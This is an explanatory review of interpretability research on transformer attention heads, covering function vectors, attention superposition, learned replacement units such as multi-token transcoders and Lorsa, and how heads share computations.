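One causal test is to add a head's unusual output to the residual stream while the model processes another prompt, and see whether the answer changes. Given "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", a model can infer that the task is to name the opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of such a task, which they call a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream in a prompt without examples, the model could perform the task.

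*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes causal mediation, Todd and colleagues' method for selecting the heads. Researchers average a head's output over prompts for one task, then shuffle the answers in the prompts' examples so that the examples no longer show the task. They patch the average into the shuffled prompts and measure how much this helps the model recover the correct answer.

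Adler and colleagues instead take each head's average output at the final colon and subtract the mean-field prediction for a colon. They select the ten heads for which the remaining vector is longest. This needs one run of the model per prompt and no shuffled examples. To compare the methods, they tried both sets of heads with both kinds of vector in Gemma-2 2B. The table shows the share of correct answers on new questions without examples:

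| Task | Causally selected heads, full output | Causally selected heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, full output | Mean-field heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital of a country | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
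| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Adler and colleagues call the results of the two selection methods comparable, but this is more accurate overall than for individual tasks. The methods share only two or three of their ten heads in Gemma. The mean-field heads do better on past tense and translation but fail completely on capitals and currencies. Their output on capital prompts is unusual, yet adding it in other contexts does not make the model name the right capital. A large deviation therefore does not by itself show that a head carries the task.

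Subtracting the average seems useful for heads found by causal mediation, since it matches or improves the result on all six tasks. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the methods have four to seven heads in common and perform about equally well.

In GPT-2 small, adding the deviation vector for capitals made the model answer all 120 new questions with a capital city, but almost never the right one. The vector seems to carry the kind of answer required without enabling this small model to find the correct answer.

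## Whether a single head is the right unit of analysis

Adler and colleagues' ranking gives each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads a single score, which makes sense if heads are the natural units of an attention layer. But several heads can share one function, as the name movers and their backups do, and one head can have several unrelated functions. Some researchers therefore train new units that can span several heads. Others argue that a task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so how the work is divided among them is partly arbitrary.

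### The case for heads

Each head computes one attention pattern with one softmax, and sources compete only within that softmax. When both signals were present, the hypothetical head for years and line breaks wrote only $0.50\,z_1 + 0.50\,z_2$. Two separate heads with one role each would write $0.98\,z_1 + 0.98\,z_2$. A description that splits a head into its roles therefore also has to account for this competition.

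Familiar heads also reappear when the inputs change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the circuits that Pythia models use on inputs from different frequency bands. In each model, the circuits share a core, which includes every head classed as an induction head in Pythia-1B and seven of the eight in Pythia-410M. This supports treating induction heads as stable parts of a model. However, a search over whole heads cannot show whether part of a head would be enough, or what else the head does.

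Luger and colleagues think heads are probably harder to interpret than what they call attentional features, the units they are looking for. They study heads anyway, because nobody yet knows what attentional features look like in general. They expect such a feature to resemble a head, perhaps with a different width or a modified softmax.

### Attention superposition

In attention superposition, several heads together perform one attentional computation that none of them performs alone. In an invented example, two heads operate at the token "to". Head 1 copies the content of its sources, and head 2 writes the same content with the opposite sign.

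| Source | Attention, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Head 1 minus head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| "store" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Start marker | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

Head 1 seems to attend equally to "Mary" and "store", and head 2 seems to attend mainly to "store" and its resting position, the start marker. Neither pattern on its own suggests that the model is selecting "Mary", but together the two heads copy only "Mary" if the start marker's value vector is close to zero.

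Bushnaq and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for a layer that spreads a set of computations over a smaller number of heads. A computation can be spread over several heads for other reasons. For instance, it may need to move more information than one head can carry.

A head can be polysemantic without being in superposition. Since it can write its roles along different directions, later layers may need only its output to tell them apart. A polysemantic neuron has only one output direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart, which is superposition by definition. Luger and colleagues make this argument but have not determined whether their line-width head is in superposition.

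Polysemantic heads are weaker evidence for attention superposition than is commonly argued, because a single head could carry several roles by itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists such heads as evidence, including successor heads that also complete acronyms. Demonstrating superposition requires showing that a single role depends on several heads.

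*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small artificial model, with one layer and two heads, that solves a task requiring information from several source tokens. What the model has to copy from one source depends on other sources that the head is not attending to. The two heads solve the task perfectly by forming interference patterns, in which each head's output makes sense only when combined with the other's.

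### Evidence from language models

To look for attention superposition in a language model, Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders in 2025. A multi-token transcoder is a substitute for an attention layer, made of many small features. Each feature reads one direction at every source, moves the result to the destination and writes it along one direction there. The features do not compute attention patterns of their own. Each one uses a learned mixture of the patterns of the original heads:

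$$g_f(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_{h} c_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij} \Big)\, a_f(j)$$

Here $a_f(j)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at the source, $g_f(i)$ is what arrives at the destination, and $c_{f,h}$ is the feature's loading on head $h$. Loadings can be negative, so in the example above, a feature with loadings of 1 and −1 would isolate "Mary".

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Others attended to the current token and, with a negative sign, to the previous one. No single head can do this, because softmax weights are never negative.

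They then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and much more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether attention features extend over several layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features to reach the same error. From these preliminary results, they concluded that models have attention superposition across both heads and layers.

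He and colleagues report that about 25% of the units their method learns are spread over several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M handles induction for the word "you" and corresponds almost equally to two heads in layer 5.

In May 2026, however, Luger and colleagues, a group that includes Jermyn, wrote that they still suspect that attention superposition occurs but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Their line-breaking heads do not qualify because each can be interpreted alone, even though they perform a complex task together.

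Both statements can be true, because the 2025 results have other possible explanations. Suppose three ordinary induction heads all copy the same name. A transcoder with free loadings can describe this with one active feature, but it needs three if each feature may use only one head, even though each head makes sense by itself. Similarly, the value vectors in layers 4 and 10 both come from the residual stream. If a property of a token is still in the stream at layer 10, the joint SAE can represent it once, while the separate SAEs have to represent it twice. Jermyn and colleagues also picked these two layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so some duplication would not be surprising.

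Duplication gives no obvious reason why features limited to one head should attend to unrelated tokens, so the 2025 results still favour attention superposition to some extent. The evidence does not yet include a specific computation that someone has traced through several heads and shown to be absent from each of them.

The "you" unit described by He and colleagues does not meet this standard either. It corresponds to two heads, both of them induction heads, so each may do the job in a recognisable way.

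### A previous-token behaviour in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues provide causal evidence that heads share a computation. They studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces are needed on any given text. The model must also keep working when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

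For the query matrix of head $h$, the split is

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_c^h\, v_c^{T}$$

All heads in the layer share the reading direction $v_c$, while $u_c^h$ can differ from head to head, so a piece can belong to several heads. The method splits the key matrix the same way, which makes the attention score a sum over pairs of query and key pieces.

Head L1H1 is the clearest previous-token head in this model and puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also attend to that token a good deal. The researchers found one query piece and one key piece whose combined effect on the score is strongest at short distances, both in L1H1 and in other heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the other query pieces had no noticeable effect.

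Heads that attend to the previous token may still move different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that these heads' OV circuits read from, and found that the subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. They suggest that several heads together may read more of the previous token's stream than one head could, but call the evidence weak.

The same query piece also combines with a key piece that is active on punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. This pair directs attention to the boundaries of clauses and lines, with L1H4 attending to boundaries many tokens back and L1H0 and L1H5 attending to closer ones.

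These results show that a head is not always the smallest useful unit, and that the same unit can appear in several heads. They do not provide the example Luger and colleagues are looking for, because anyone can recognise L1H1 as a previous-token head from its own attention pattern. Removing the query piece is also a rather broad intervention, since it is active on 96.7% of tokens and is the largest in the layer.

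### Learned units in place of heads

The best case for learned units is that they could solve both problems at once. If one head has several unrelated roles, the roles write to different directions, and each can become a separate unit. If several heads share a role, their outputs add up to one vector, which a single unit can represent. Three existing methods use this idea but keep different parts of the original heads:

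| Method | What it learns | What it takes over from the original heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | A dictionary of output directions | The layer's finished output, and with it all the attention patterns |
| Multi-token transcoder | What each feature reads and writes, and how it mixes the heads | The attention patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | What each unit reads and writes, and new query and key matrices | Nothing, except that it learns to imitate the layer's output |

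Attention-output SAEs are the easiest to train, because they need the activations of only one position at a time. Kissane and colleagues used them for their survey of GPT-2 small. Different heads can produce the same feature on different prompts. The feature is also visible only at the destination, so finding out where the information came from takes further work. Jermyn and colleagues added these features to their maps of how a model reaches a prediction and found them less helpful than expected, partly because one could often guess them from the rest of the map.

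Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoders because these show both ends of the movement. To test whether the two ends need to be learned together, they also trained a version whose source features came from an ordinary SAE and could each move through only one head. Its features were harder to interpret than those of a transcoder limited to one head per feature, and it was usually no more accurate, except when very few features were active. This suggests that where a feature moves and what it carries depend on each other. But multi-token transcoders take attention patterns as given and cannot explain how those patterns form, so Jermyn and colleagues turned to QK diagonalisation.

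He and colleagues designed Lorsa to learn the patterns too. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Unit $u$ computes

$$z_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\,(w^u \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z_i^u\, o^u$$

where $w^u$ is the direction it reads at the source and $o^u$ the direction it writes. Only the $K$ units with the largest $z_i^u$ contribute at each position. The sizes for the two models they studied are:

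| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |

Lorsa's units include many narrower versions of known heads, such as induction, succession and copy suppression heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also include units for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of these fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. An automated test on Pythia-160M rated Lorsa units about as interpretable as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties for Lorsa.

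The last row of the table shows Lorsa's main weakness. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 units shares one QK circuit, which is as wide as an original head's. When He and colleagues tried narrower circuits, performance dropped considerably. Such a group is therefore almost an ordinary head, apart from the limit on active units. The units in a group often have related functions, but some groups have no clear theme. Most Lorsa units are also never or almost never active, and the researchers' early attempts to find units that compose through their queries or keys failed.

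### Why single output directions split some behaviours

All three methods give each unit a single output direction, so the unit's OV circuit has rank one. Luger and colleagues object that this breaks up behaviours that may be better understood as wholes. An induction head that can copy $r$ independent kinds of content needs an OV matrix of rank at least $r$, so representing it takes at least $r$ rank-one units. The methods therefore split a single rule, "copy whatever came next last time", into many units.

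Lorsa seems to divide induction this way in Pythia-160M, where its units include separate ones for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Succession has the same problem, since a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3" writes a different vector each time. If the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one general role, these methods would divide that role into many pieces too.

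One way to reassemble the pieces is to group features that use the heads in the same proportions. Jermyn and colleagues did this for their transcoders and found clusters for induction, delimiters and code. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural boundary between narrow rules and broad ones, although the researchers had expected many small clusters for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. A method that fixes the rank, at one or any other value, would therefore fit some behaviours badly.

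An earlier attempt by the same group let the rank vary. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate the original layer, and penalised each head by

$$\Big[\, \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \Big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose that $\beta = 0.75$ and every nonzero singular value is 1. A head that holds four independent rules, such as "after 'keep … in', predict 'mind'", has a nuclear norm of 4 in both circuits and a penalty of $16^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads with one rule each would have a total penalty of 4, so training favours splitting them. An induction head that matches along four directions and copies along four others also has a penalty of 8. Splitting it into rank-one heads would take one for each combination, with a total penalty of 16, so training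 favours keeping it whole.

In theory, this is what one would want from a method for finding attentional features. When the researchers trained the replacement layer, some of its heads followed simple rules and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They suspect they had not optimised the training well, and moved on to simpler experiments.

### When only the sum matters

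Learned units and original heads both divide a layer's output into parts, but the task may not determine how to divide it. Later layers read the residual stream after all the heads have written to it, so two sets of heads whose outputs have the same sum have the same effect on everything that follows.

For example, suppose a model has to track two independent things, and the influence of past tokens fades quickly for one and slowly for the other. Let $p$ be the attention pattern that suits the first and $q$ the one that suits the second. With two heads, the simplest solution is to give each thing its own head. But the heads could also have the patterns

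$$A^1 = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,q, \qquad A^2 = 0.25\,p + 0.75\,q$$

If the OV circuits multiply the first kind of content by 1.5 in head 1 and by −0.5 in head 2, the total is $1.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = p$, as before. For the second kind of content, swapping the two factors gives $q$. Both heads now look like mixtures, but the layer's output is the same.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests whether training produces such mixtures. This is hard to determine in language models because nobody knows the underlying computations in advance, so the study trains transformers on artificial sequences governed by several independent hidden factors. An analogy is a sequence of playing cards whose suits follow one rule and whose ranks follow another.

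*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that a model trained on data of this kind represents each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream. Each subspace has about two dimensions and is orthogonal to the others. Before training, the activations were spread over roughly 100 dimensions.

The ICML study found that some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with others to handle one factor, and some contribute to several, so the heads need not be divided up as neatly as the subspaces. Which of these occurs depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data (the eigenvalues that govern how it changes from step to step).

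To recover the computation when individual attention maps are unreadable, the study introduces effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits do to the subspace in question. In the simple case where head $h$ multiplies everything in subspace $S$ by a factor $m_S^h$, the idea comes down to

$$E_{ij}^{S} = \sum_h m_S^h\, A_{ij}^h$$

In the example with two mixed heads, this gives $p$ for one subspace and $q$ for the other. The same sum explains how the two heads at "to" could copy "Mary".

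### One head with opposite signs on two tasks

An attention model trained on linear regression shows how heads can share work. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single attention layer on prompts with 40 solved examples and one new case. Each example has six input numbers and two answers. The first answer depends only on inputs 1 to 4 and the second only on inputs 3 to 6, so the two regression tasks share inputs 3 and 4.

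With a single task, the heads form opposing groups. Positive heads give more weight to examples that resemble the new case and add up their answers, while negative heads give more weight to those that resemble it least and subtract theirs. Together they approximate one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a line. With two tasks and four heads, each task has its own pair.

A model with three heads has too few to form two pairs. In the reported run, all three heads worked on both tasks, and head 3 acted as a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second. The model still computed nearly the same prediction as the four-head model.

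To see why this works, let $\omega_S^h$ be how strongly head $h$ compares examples on a group of inputs $S$, and $\mu_n^h$ how strongly it writes to answer $n$. When the $\omega$ values are small, as they are after training, the importance of inputs $S$ for answer $n$ is

$$\sum_h \mu_n^h\, \omega_S^h$$

This sum should be about 1 if the answer depends on those inputs and 0 if it does not. The $\mu$ values for each answer must also add up to zero. Nothing else about the individual heads matters for the prediction. The following invented values meet the conditions, except that the scale is changed to make the target 3 instead of 1:

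| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on answer 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Effect on answer 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison on inputs 1–2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Comparison on inputs 3–4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison on inputs 5–6 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For answer 1, inputs 5–6 get $(-1)(-1) + 2 \cdot 0 + (-1) \cdot 1 = 0$, so they have no influence, as required. Head 3 compares examples on these inputs and writes to answer 1, but head 1 cancels the result. Someone who studied head 3 alone would wrongly conclude that inputs 5–6 affect the first answer.

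The pattern for three heads varied from one training run to the next, which fits the view that the task doesn't determine how the heads divide the work. But this is a tiny model with two tasks, and its attention is nearly uniform, so the softmax behaves almost like a linear function. When a head attends sharply to one source, as a name mover does, there are fewer ways to divide the work, because each head's attention weights must be positive and sum to one.

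The sum is also harder to use in a language model than in the artificial tasks, where the researchers know in advance which subspaces or inputs belong together. They would first have to find the language model's subspaces, for instance with an SAE, and any mistakes would carry over into the sum. Even a correct sum would describe only what the heads move together. It wouldn't explain why each head attends to particular sources, which depends on that head's own queries and keys.
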